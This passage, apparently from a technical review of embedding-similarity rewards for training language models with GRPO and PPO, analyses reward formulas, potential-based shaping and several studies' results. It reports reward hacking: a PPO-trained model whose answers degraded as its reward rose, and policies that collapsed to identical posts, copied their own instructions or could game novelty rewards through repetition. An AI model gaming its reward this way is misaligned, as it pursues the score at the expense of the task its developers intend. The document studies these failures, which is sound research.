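For example, an answer with similarities of 0.85 to the reference and 0.70 to the average gets 0.6. A more generic answer, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.75, gets 0.2. The subtraction can therefore lower answers to the same question by different amounts, rather than shifting them all equally.

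Each answer could also earn 1 point for the right multiple-choice option, 1 for the correct format, and a reward for including some reasoning before the answer. To compare rewards, Pappone and colleagues kept these parts and replaced the similarity term with either a language model's judgment or ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

Three language models then compared pairs of explanations without being told which system had written each one. Pappone and colleagues used the models' choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

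| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| GRPO with similarity | 1554 |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Textbooks only | 1504 |
| Textbooks and fine-tuning | 1485 |
| GRPO with a language-model judge | 1481 |
| Baseline | 1467 |

On the standard Elo scale, the rating gaps imply that judges would prefer the similarity-trained model to the ROUGE-L-trained one about 57% of the time, ignoring ties, and to the baseline 62% of the time. They would prefer it to the model trained on the combined reward only about 52% of the time, which is weak evidence that adding ROUGE-L does harm.

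The choice of reward had almost no effect on accuracy. On questions in logic, mathematics and physics, the model trained with the similarity reward got 58.1% right, and the models trained with ROUGE-L or a judge both got 58.0%. The baseline got 46.5%, but textbook training and fine-tuning had also raised accuracy without reinforcement learning. All the GRPO versions had the same separate reward for correct answers, so their similar accuracy is unsurprising. Any benefit from the similarity reward would be in how the model explained its answers.

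Pappone and colleagues describe the explanations as clearer and more faithful, but they measured only which explanation a language model preferred. No tutors or students rated the explanations. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers, which Pappone and colleagues mention as a drawback of using such judges for rewards. The paper doesn't compare the lengths of the explanations, so length could account for some of the gap.

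ROUGE-L is also a fairly weak baseline. PrefBERT, a small scorer that Li and colleagues trained on human-style quality ratings, gave better results as a GRPO reward than ROUGE-L or BERTScore, and people who read the answers agreed. None of these studies compared PrefBERT with the cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings, so it is unclear whether training a scorer on quality ratings is worth the extra work.

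### An encoder fine-tuned for Tibetan

Plashchinsky used existing encoders, as did Pappone and colleagues. This approach is harder for a language with little text online, because a general encoder may not have learned the language well enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned an encoder to compute rewards for Tibetan in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. The "alignment tax" in the title is the loss of general ability that often follows when developers train a model on a narrow new task.

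They started from CINO, a multilingual encoder with extra training on Tibetan and other minority languages of China, and trained it contrastively on Chinese sentences paired with their Tibetan translations. They report that this separated meanings better than training on one language alone, including within each language. They also built a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence, and the similarity scores followed the intended order.

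*Bridging the Semantic Gap* (2025) also trained an encoder for its reward, as part of teaching a model to write database queries. The encoder was trained to match questions in different languages, and the paper describes the reward as the similarity between the user's question and the same question in English. If the score depends only on the two questions, every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, and GRPO cancels it out. In the Tibetan study, the score could vary between answers because the encoder compared the policy's output with a reference.

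#### The reward

If s is the cosine similarity between the answer and the reference, the similarity reward is

R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ corresponds to the adequacy the policy had reached before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues don't give its value. If it were 0.5, similarities of 0.4 and 0.5 would both earn 0, a similarity of 0.8 would earn 0.6, and a perfect match would earn 1. The main effect under GRPO is that all answers below the threshold earn the same similarity reward.

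The encoder had learned to place Tibetan and Chinese sentences with the same meaning close together, so a mixture of the two languages could still score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a script check, which looks at the characters in the answer and gives R_lang = 1 if the language is consistent and 0 if it is mixed. The total is

R = 1.5 R_sim + 1.0 R_lang

They call the check a hard constraint, but in this formula it is a bonus. A mixed-language answer with R_sim = 0.9 gets 1.35, more than the 1.30 for a consistent answer with R_sim = 0.2. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) describes a stricter version that gives zero total reward to any answer that fails the language check. That study had no reference answers, and a cross-encoder compared the output with the source text instead. The reward still needed penalties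 for length and repetition to discourage degenerate output.

#### Training and results

The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained it separately to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write headlines for Tibetan news articles. For translation, they first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable output, then ran GRPO on about 90,000 more, with eight answers per prompt. For headlines, they ran GRPO on about 15,000 examples. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-4B on all the same data with supervised fine-tuning.

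GRPO improved on the initial fine-tuning. For translation, BLEU rose from 0.395 to 0.452 and similarity from 0.559 to 0.716. For headlines, ROUGE-L rose from 0.220 to 0.253 and similarity from 0.577 to 0.640. The similarity gains are weaker evidence of improvement than the BLEU and ROUGE-L gains, because the reward included similarity but not the other two metrics.

The comparison with full supervised fine-tuning had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge and measured general ability with CMRC, a Chinese reading test.

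| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO with similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation** | | |
| BLEU | 0.601 | 0.452 |
| Similarity to reference | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Judge's preference | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| CMRC average | 41.82 | 46.97 |
| **Headlines** | | |
| ROUGE-L | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Similarity to reference | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Judge's preference | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| CMRC average | 44.20 | 45.10 |

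Supervised fine-tuning was clearly better at translation. Its outputs were also more similar to the references on both tasks, although only GRPO trained the policy directly on similarity. When good references are plentiful and the test data resembles the training data, imitating the references can be a more efficient way to get close to them than rewarding similarity.

A news article can have many good headlines, but training a model to copy the reference word for word penalises all the others. The judge preferred the GRPO headlines even though they shared fewer words with the references, which fits the case for rewarding similarity in meaning rather than wording. The gap of 16 points would be too large to be chance if the judge compared all 621 test articles. But Zhang and colleagues shouldn't call these headlines "human-preferred", because no people took part in the evaluation. They also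 don't report checking how well GPT-5.2 judges Tibetan.

The translation data came mostly from image descriptions, so it covered a narrow range of language. Zhang and colleagues argue that this inflated the scores of supervised fine-tuning. The argument is somewhat convincing for BLEU, but the judge also preferred the fine-tuned model's translations by a wide margin. It's also unclear whether the policy translated into Tibetan or from it. The script check is meant to keep the output in Tibetan, but the judge's prompt refers to translations of a Tibetan text. If the output was Chinese, the translation results are only weak evidence of whether the model learned to write Tibetan.

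To test what the translation models had learned beyond translation, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each on 1,000 headline examples. The model previously trained with GRPO reached a similarity of 0.569, compared with 0.546 for the model previously trained with supervised fine-tuning. On ROUGE-L, the GRPO model scored slightly lower, at 0.192 compared with 0.194. Both models did better than the original Qwen3-4B, but the differences between the two are too small to show that the similarity reward improved the model's general grasp of Tibetan.

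#### What preserved the model's general ability

After translation training, the GRPO model scored about five points higher on CMRC than the supervised one. After headline training, the lead was less than one point. Zhang and colleagues also measured each translation model's loss when predicting the words of the CMRC passages, where lower is better. The loss was 2.61 for the original model, 2.85 for the GRPO model and 3.25 for the supervised model. GRPO therefore caused some damage, but less than supervised training did. The results don't include the original model's CMRC score.

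They credit the meaning-based reward together with reinforcement learning's limits on each update. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve embeddings, is that in GRPO the policy learns from answers it wrote itself. These are already fairly probable under the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning pushes the policy towards text it might never have written. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that such on-policy training matches supervised fine-tuning on a new task with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and that this divergence predicts how much the model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traced the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, rather than to the KL penalty or the method of computing advantages.

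Supervised fine-tuning also went through the data three times to GRPO's once, and its learning rate was 40 times higher. The two methods need different settings, so the higher rate doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair, but Zhang and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference in results to the type of training. A GRPO run with a different reward would have been a better test of whether the embeddings mattered. The researchers did train such models, but the published comparison gives only the models' similarity scores, not their CMRC results.

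#### Removing parts of the reward

That comparison used the translation task and four combinations of rewards:

| Reward | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and script check | 0.7164 |
| BLEU and script check | 0.6375 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and script check | 0.6175 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.2312 |

The policy that scored highest on similarity was trained with similarity as its only reward for content, so its lead is unsurprising. A judge's preferences or human ratings for the four models would have been more informative. More surprisingly, adding the embedding reward to BLEU and the script check slightly lowered similarity, from 0.6375 to 0.6175. Zhang and colleagues say BLEU pulled the policy back towards the wording of the reference, but this doesn't explain the drop, because BLEU was part of the reward in both cases.

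The script check made by far the largest difference. Without it, similarity fell to 0.2312, well below the policy's 0.5593 before GRPO. Zhang and colleagues report that the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese when the check was missing. They report no run with embedding similarity alone, so we don't know whether a pure similarity reward would have failed in the same way.

The low score also doesn't look like ordinary reward hacking. If the policy had exploited the encoder with mixed-language text, similarity should have been high and the translations bad, but similarity collapsed. The threshold may have contributed. Once all of a group's answers fall below τ, they get the same similarity reward of 0, so that part of the reward can't move the policy back towards the reference. BLEU would then be the only remaining training signal. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and unstable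 training could have had the same result.

They also tried adding a reward for length. It didn't improve the translations, and it lowered the CMRC score by about 2 points, which suggests that the choice of reward can affect forgetting even when all the training is on-policy.

### Similarity to past successes

Some tasks have no single good answer to use as a reference, but do have records of what worked before. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to write social media posts about news articles. They collected Bluesky posts that linked to articles and rewarded the model for writing posts similar to the popular ones.

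They scored each past post by adding up its likes, replies and reposts, with a reply counting as 4 likes and a repost as 9. Because people with many followers get more reactions, they subtracted the author's average over recent posts with links. They then rescaled the results to a success score w between 0 and 1. For a new post y, the reward before penalties was

R(y) = max over past posts y′ of [cos(y, y′) × w(y′)]

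The encoder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, widely used sentence-transformer. Suppose a new post has a similarity of 0.9 to a past post with a success score of 0.3, and 0.5 to another with a success score of 0.9. Multiplying similarity by success gives 0.27 and 0.45, and the reward is the larger product, 0.45. A post can therefore get a higher reward for loosely resembling a successful post than for closely resembling an unsuccessful one.

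This reward needs no reference for each prompt, but its formula searches all past posts, not only those about the same article. Because topic strongly affects similarity, a post can gain reward by drifting towards the subject of an earlier popular post, and the formula doesn't measure whether the post is true to its article. Using a reference for each prompt avoids this problem. Popularity is also an unreliable measure of quality. Krishnan and Evans note that a post can do well because of controversy or manipulation, or badly because of its timing.

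In their first run of 347 steps, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps, with rewards in one group ranging from 0.21 to 0.48. Over the next 20 steps the posts became more alike, and rewards in a typical group ranged from 0.35 to 0.38. After about 100 steps, all eight posts in a group were identical and contained little more than the article's title and a link.

Krishnan and Evans conclude that the model had learned that identical answers were safe because they produce no update, but GRPO doesn't reward a policy for avoiding updates. More likely, the policy moved towards the plain title and link because they earned a moderate reward without triggering any penalties for bad output. Once all eight posts were the same, every advantage was zero and the reward could no longer move the policy away.

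To prevent this, Krishnan and Evans penalised posts in the same group whose similarity to one another was above 0.9. The model then began repeating phrases within a single post. When they penalised that too, it started copying out its own instructions. The penalties could now total more than the usual positive reward of 0.1 to 0.8, so copying familiar text was safer than trying something new. They cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the total below half of a typical positive reward.

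A later run of 200 steps gave better results on six test prompts. The trained model finished all its posts, compared with 67% for the original model, and its average score for engagement quality rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5. Krishnan and Evans call these figures preliminary observations, not statistically tested results. They had not yet published the model's posts on Bluesky to see whether people responded.

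## Turning a similarity score into a shaped reward

Reinforcement learning researchers use "reward shaping" to mean two things. One is transforming the score an answer already has, for example by raising a cosine similarity to a power. The other is adding rewards along the way, so that an agent gets some credit before it finishes a long task. Transforming the score may have no effect on training, and adding rewards may cause the agent to stop pursuing the task.

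### Rescaling has no effect under GRPO

Suppose we multiply every reward in a GRPO group by a positive number a and then add a number b. The group's mean changes from μ to aμ + b. Its standard deviation changes from s to as, because adding a constant doesn't change the spread. The advantage of answer i becomes

(arᵢ + b − (aμ + b)) / (as) = a(rᵢ − μ) / (as) = (rᵢ − μ) / s

which is what it was before. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, give this proof, and their GRPO runs with two kinds of linear rescaling closely followed the run without any. Stretching similarities of 0.6 to 0.9 over a scale from 0 to 100 therefore achieves nothing.

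The result is specific to GRPO. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so only the added constant cancels. In PPO the KL penalty is usually part of the reward, and multiplying the similarity by 10 makes that penalty ten times weaker relative to the similarity.

The table shows the advantages under several versions of the reward for four answers whose similarities to the reference are 0.81, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.86.

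| Reward for similarity s | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | −1.39 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| 100s − 50 | −1.39 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| s⁴ | −1.36 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| s, capped at 0.84 | −1.63 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0 up to 0.84, then rising to 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| s, plus 1 point for the first answer only | 1.73 | −0.61 | −0.59 | −0.54 |

The similarities span only 0.05, but they still produce a full-sized update because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a harmless change of wording can move an answer's similarity by 0.03, much of the update in the first row comes from noise.

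Raising the similarity to the fourth power, as Plashchinsky did, barely changes the advantages in this group, because the curve is nearly straight over so short a range. The effect is larger when the scores are far apart. For similarities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it lowers the second answer's advantage from −0.37 to −0.83 and raises the fourth's from 1.10 to 1.40.

A threshold like the one in the Tibetan study changes the narrow group much more. Three answers tie at zero, and the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 however slightly it exceeds the threshold, even with a similarity of 0.841. The threshold removes the noise among the low scorers but makes the update depend entirely on which answers exceed it.

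### Mixing similarity with other rewards

A multiplier matters again once similarity is only one part of the reward. In the last row of the table, the answer with the lowest similarity gets an extra point because it is the only correct one. The update then depends almost entirely on that point. Similarity would need a weight of 20 for the gap of 0.05 to offset it.

If all four answers are correct, however, the extra point is a constant and cancels, so the advantages are again those in the first row. A similarity term added only to break ties therefore produces full-sized updates on every prompt that the policy always gets right. The same happens when a reward combines similarity with an entailment check and every answer passes.

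One way to control the balance is to standardise the parts of the reward separately before adding them, using the mean and standard deviation over the whole training batch. A batch contains many prompts, so a prompt with four correct answers no longer determines the scale by itself. But GRPO then standardises the total within each group, which still enlarges a small similarity difference when nothing else varies.

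### Bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues also tested whether limiting the reward prevents reward hacking. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO and a learned reward model whose scores had no upper limit. In the ordinary run, the reward kept rising, but the answers got worse once it passed about 6. When asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, the trained model wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics".

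Their remedy was to replace the reward r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer by the starting model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one. It rises fastest when the two answers score the same and levels off towards 1.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

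| Reward | After one pass over the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Bounding the reward made it much less important to stop training at the right moment, but it didn't produce a better model. Testing checkpoints regularly and keeping the best one would have worked just as well with the unmodified reward.

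Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to PPO's value model, which has trouble predicting very large rewards. GRPO has no value model, and they saw no reward hacking in their GRPO runs. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but so did the reward. They tested only one small model with one kind of reward, so the result is weak evidence that GRPO prevents reward hacking in general.

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a similarity reward is already bounded, but the bound doesn't make it accurate, since a bad answer can have a similarity of 0.9 to the reference. They also found that the probabilities implied by the reward model agreed with the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, and beyond that the win rates dropped. If similarity also stops tracking quality above some level, capping the reward there would remove the incentive to raise similarity further. In the earlier group,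 capping similarity at 0.84 gives the top two answers the same advantage.

Fu and colleagues also recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. In their tests, a curve that started slowly and levelled off abruptly led to lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later. Fourth powers and thresholds also start slowly, and the fourth power is steepest at the highest scores, where Fu and colleagues found their own reward least reliable. None of these studies compared fast-starting and slow-starting curves on a similarity reward.

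### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards during a task can lead an agent to collect them repeatedly instead of finishing the task, a problem that transforming a final score can't cause. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

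Klassen gives a simpler version with numbers. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 points overall and a move back loses 1. Moving back and forth then gains 1 point per round trip, and without a time limit this eventually adds up to more than the 100 points for arriving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. They gave every state s, or situation that the agent can be in, a number Φ(s) called its potential. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

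F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road give +3 for a move forward and −3 for a move back. A round trip then costs 2 points, as it did without any bonus.

The general result follows from adding up the bonuses over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the ends:

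F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γ^(T−1) F(s_{T−1}, s_T) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every way of doing the task gets the same addition, so the bonuses don't change which way is best, even if the potential is badly wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length, the only requirement is that every final state has a potential of 0. The potential may even change during training.

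According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the condition means that, without discounting, the bonuses around any loop back to the same state must add up to zero. A general form of this rule is necessary as well as sufficient, according to the slides, so a bonus that breaks it will change the best policy in at least some environments.

If the bonuses don't change which policy is best, their only benefit is to help the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonuses have the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is.

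### When a similarity bonus meets the condition

Suppose the similarity between an agent's progress and a description of the goal starts at 0.2 and is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 after the next three steps. If the reward at each step is the similarity itself, the agent receives 1.6 points over those steps. Each further step near the goal adds about 0.7, which gives the agent an incentive to delay finishing.

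Using similarity as the potential rewards the agent only for changes in similarity. With γ = 1, if the similarity score goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.7, the bonuses are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3. At the end the potential drops to 0, which gives a last bonus of −0.7. The total is −0.2, the negative of the starting score, whatever the agent did in between.

*PixL2R* (2020) built a bonus of this kind. It trained a model to score how well an agent's actions so far matched a written description of the task, and used that score as the potential. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already extended the proof to potentials that depend on the agent's past actions. Comparing an agent's behavior with a description usually requires such a potential.

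Most similarity rewards for language models don't meet the condition. If a developer adds the similarity of the finished answer to a correctness reward, the final state has a nonzero potential, and the addition can change which answer is best. If similarity is the whole reward, the guarantee doesn't apply because there is no separate objective to preserve.

Potential-based shaping bonuses cancel out in GRPO. All answers in a group start from the same prompt, so with the same discounting throughout, the bonuses add the same −Φ(s₀) to each answer's total reward. GRPO removes this term when it subtracts the group mean. A potential-based similarity bonus can therefore help only an algorithm that credits each step separately.

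Some bonuses don't meet the condition but are less risky than a bonus given at every step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that a bonus given only once, for reaching a milestone, can't accumulate through repetition, though it can still change which course of action is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another option, which is to reduce the added rewards during training until only the original objective remains. The same paper describes a case in which researchers proposed a way to convert any bonus into potential-based form, and others later showed that the conversion could change the best policy.

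### Credit for good steps in failed runs

Language-model agents often get a single reward at the end of a task. Suppose an agent has to heat an apple and put it on a table. Two runs find the apple, but one later leaves it in the wrong place. Ordinary GRPO raises the probability of finding the apple because of the successful run and lowers it because of the failed one.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, use text similarity to reduce this conflict. Their method, SCPO, extends an algorithm called GiGPO. GiGPO gives each step the advantage of its whole run, plus a second advantage that compares the step with others taken from the same state in different runs. SCPO changes only the second part, and only for failed runs:

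1. From a group of eight runs at the same task, it takes the longest successful one as the reference.
2. It turns each step into a short text containing the action and what the agent then observed.
3. A cross-encoder, which training leaves unchanged, scores every failed step against every reference step from 0 to 1.
4. A failed step earns credit if it scores at least 0.6 against a reference step that comes later than any the run has already earned credit for.

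For a score of M, the credit is

(M − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4)

so a score of 0.9 earns 0.83 and a score of 0.6 earns 0.33. SCPO multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the step's return. The advantage of the whole run still depends only on whether it succeeded.

The rule about later reference steps prevents the agent from profiting by repetition. Agents often return to the same room or retry an action, and each time the text closely resembles a step in the successful run. If every match earned credit, an agent that opened the fridge 20 times with a score of 0.9 would collect 16.7 points before weighting. Under SCPO, it can earn credit for that reference step only once, and a run can't collect more credits than the reference has steps. The credits are milestone bonuses rather than differences in potential. Xu and colleagues say the rule doesn't guarantee a better policy.

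They tested SCPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Test | GRPO | GiGPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | 93.7 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 77.5 |

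The gains were largest on tasks with more chances to make partial progress. With the smaller model, the success rate for placing two objects rose from 76.4% to 90.9%. Xu and colleagues used GiGPO's published settings, but they took its results from the original paper instead of rerunning the method.

The experiments provide less evidence about why SCPO works. Without the rule against repeated credit, the smaller model still completed 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks, 3.6 points fewer than with the rule. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across SCPO's three runs, which was 4.1 points. The argument against rewarding repetition is sound, but this test is too noisy to show how much rewarding it hurts performance in practice.

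The credit also doesn't follow progress through the failed run in the usual sense, because by default SCPO processes a run's steps in an order the training software sets to balance text lengths across processors. A run could therefore do the right things in the wrong order and still earn full credit. Processing the steps in the order they happened gave 90.4%, again a difference within the noise.

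Similarity of meaning may not contribute much either. In a sample from early training, 74% of the credited steps were exact copies of a step in a successful run, with the same action and the same observation. A plain text comparison would have found those, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one, so we don't know how much the cross-encoder adds.

SCPO needs at least one success in the group, and it increased training time by about 10%. In early experiments on mathematics and code, Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement. They suggest that the cross-encoder couldn't reliably distinguish correct derivation steps from subtly wrong ones.

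### Rewarding different approaches to a problem

A developer can also reward low similarity to encourage a policy to try several approaches. In *SD-E²*, Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou (2026) trained small models to write several strategies for a problem in one output, each with its own result, followed by a final answer. They used the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to embed the reasoning in each strategy.

The reward uses two quantities. Div is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of strategies, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Uniq counts the distinct strategies by going through them in order and skipping any whose similarity to one already counted exceeds 0.8. The diversity reward is

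α if any strategy reaches the right result, and otherwise min(β, ρ × Uniq × Div)

Here α is 1, and Mishra and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.7 for the cap β and from 0.05 to 0.2 for ρ. Suppose three strategies all fail, and their pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so Div is 0.4. The second strategy is too similar to the first to count separately, so Uniq is 2. With ρ = 0.1, the reward is 0.08. The cap keeps the reward for variety alone below the reward for one correct result.

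The formula is flawed because it can reward one strategy more than two or three. Mishra and colleagues set Div to 1 when there is only one strategy, so a single failed attempt earns 0.1, more than the three attempts above. A second strategy raises the reward only if its similarity to the first is below 0.5, which may be rare for two solutions to the same word problem. With an average similarity of 0.7, the policy needs four distinct strategies to earn more than it would with one.

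The full reward also gives points for a correct final answer, any correct strategy and the right format. Mishra and colleagues compared it with a version that counted strategies without checking whether they differed, and with a GRPO reward for correctness, format and length. GSM8K contains school maths problems, AIME is a mathematics competition and MedMCQA contains medical exam questions. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the figures are percentages of correct final answers.

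| Test | Before training | Correctness, format and length | Counting strategies | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| AIME | 6.7 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| MedMCQA | 38.4 | 46.5 | 48.8 | 49.6 |

The comparison with counting is the best test of whether embeddings help, because the rest of the reward is the same. On GSM8K, the gain is 1.5 points and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (78.4 to 82.7 and 80.0 to 84.1). On MedMCQA, the gain is less than 1 point. The gain is largest on AIME, but it amounts to only about seven problems if the percentages refer to the 193 held-out test problems.

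Mishra and colleagues also report that adding the diversity reward to the correctness and format rewards raised GSM8K accuracy from 75.2% to 80.0%. This gain is larger than the effect of diversity alone, because the added reward includes α, which the policy earns for a right result however varied its strategies are.

After training, 97.2% of the GSM8K outputs contained at least one strategy with the right result. On problems like these, the embedding part of the reward would apply to only about 3% of outputs by the end, so any benefit probably came earlier in training or on harder problems. The policy also wrote 9.8 strategies per problem, compared with 5.7 under the counting reward, which gave it more chances to get one right. On AIME it wrote slightly fewer strategies than under the counting reward, so the gain there, if it is real, has another cause.

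Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could write strategies that look different but don't help. An encoder trained to match topics might give a low similarity score to two solutions that describe the same method in different words, and a high score to solutions that use different methods but mention the same objects.

### Why average distance from past outputs stops working

The diversity reward above compares strategies within one output, while other rewards compare each new output with an archive of everything the policy has written so far. The simplest version is the negative of the average cosine similarity to the archive, so unusual outputs score higher. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed why this reward stops encouraging novelty as the archive grows.

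Suppose the archive contains t outputs, and a new one has an average similarity of c to them. Its reward is −c. The policy then writes exactly the same thing again. The archive now includes the first copy, whose similarity to the second is 1, so the average is (tc + 1)/(t + 1). The reward has fallen by

(1 − c) / (t + 1)

With c = 0.1 and 10,000 outputs in the archive, the first repeat lowers the reward by only 0.00009. Raising the average similarity from 0.1 to 0.3 would take more than 2,800 copies. Until then, repeating the same unusual sentence earns a higher reward than writing a new one with an average similarity of 0.3 to the archive.

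If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine similarity to the archive equals the dot product with the archive's mean embedding. The reward therefore depends on a single direction, and the output with the highest reward is the one whose embedding points furthest away from the mean. In a large archive, the mean hardly moves as outputs are added, so the reward gives the policy a nearly fixed target instead of encouraging continued exploration.

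Zhao and colleagues average only over the k = 16 most similar outputs in the archive. The first repeat replaces one of the 16 neighbours with an exact copy. After 16 repeats, all the neighbours are copies and the reward is −1, the lowest possible value, however large the archive is. Near-copies have almost the same effect.

*Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) proved a related result for a reward based on the average distance to the nearest neighbours. If the number of possible states is finite and the agent keeps returning to all of them, the novelty reward falls to zero everywhere, leaving only the original objective. A language model can always write something new, so its novelty reward might not fade, and the policy may keep trading quality for novelty throughout training.

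## Using similarity to label, filter and order training data

In most of the methods so far, the similarity score is part of the reward while the policy trains. Developers can also use the score when preparing the data to decide which answer in a pair counts as better, which examples to keep and in what order to train on them. The policy then has less opportunity to exploit the encoder, because it never receives the score as a reward. But errors in the score can still mislabel pairs or remove useful examples.

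### Labelling answers against a reference

Lins and Xu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment*, replaced the human labelers of the classic recipe with a similarity score. Their method, RLA, needs a dataset of questions with known answers. They used 100,000 examples from MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with short reference answers and snippets of web text. RLA has five steps:

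1. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, writes three answers to each question.
2. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeds the answers and the reference, and the answers are ranked by their cosine similarity to the reference.
3. Every two answers to a question form a preference pair, with the one closer to the reference as the chosen answer. Three answers give three pairs.
4. A reward model, which also starts as Llama3-8B, learns from the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
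5. PPO trains Llama3-8B on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty.

The labels don't record the size of each gap in similarity, so a near-tie that reflects only a difference in wording counts as much as a clear win. An answer made wrong by a stray "not" could also score higher than a correct paraphrase, which would flip the label.

Developers who label pairs with a language-model judge can avoid near-ties by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese model's developers sampled four answers per prompt, scored them with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the policy from learning to prefer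 longer answers. Both rules would also work with similarity scores.

The reward model in RLA takes only the question and the answer as input, so it can score answers to questions that have no reference. It may also average out some of the random errors in the labels. Lins and Xu didn't need to score answers without references, because their PPO questions came from a dataset that included them. They could have used the cosine similarity directly as the reward, but none of their baselines did, so it is unclear whether the reward model was worth training.

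The abstract reports that RLA beat reinforcement learning with an AI judge by up to 131.8% and supervised fine-tuning by up to 50 times, though the absolute scores are less dramatic. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and UniLC tests whether it can check facts and recognise hateful or biased text.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | AI judge | RLA |
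|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO with web text, ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 39.5 | 16.6 | 38.5 |
| MS MARCO with web text, BLEU | 21.6 | 35.0 | 14.9 | 29.7 |
| TriviaQA without web text, exact match | 57.1 | 1.2 | – | 59.6 |
| TriviaQA with web text, exact match | 66.9 | 53.3 | – | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA with web text, one correct option | 40.9 | 36.6 | – | 41.4 |
| UniLC with web text, accuracy | 78.4 | 61.0 | – | 79.0 |

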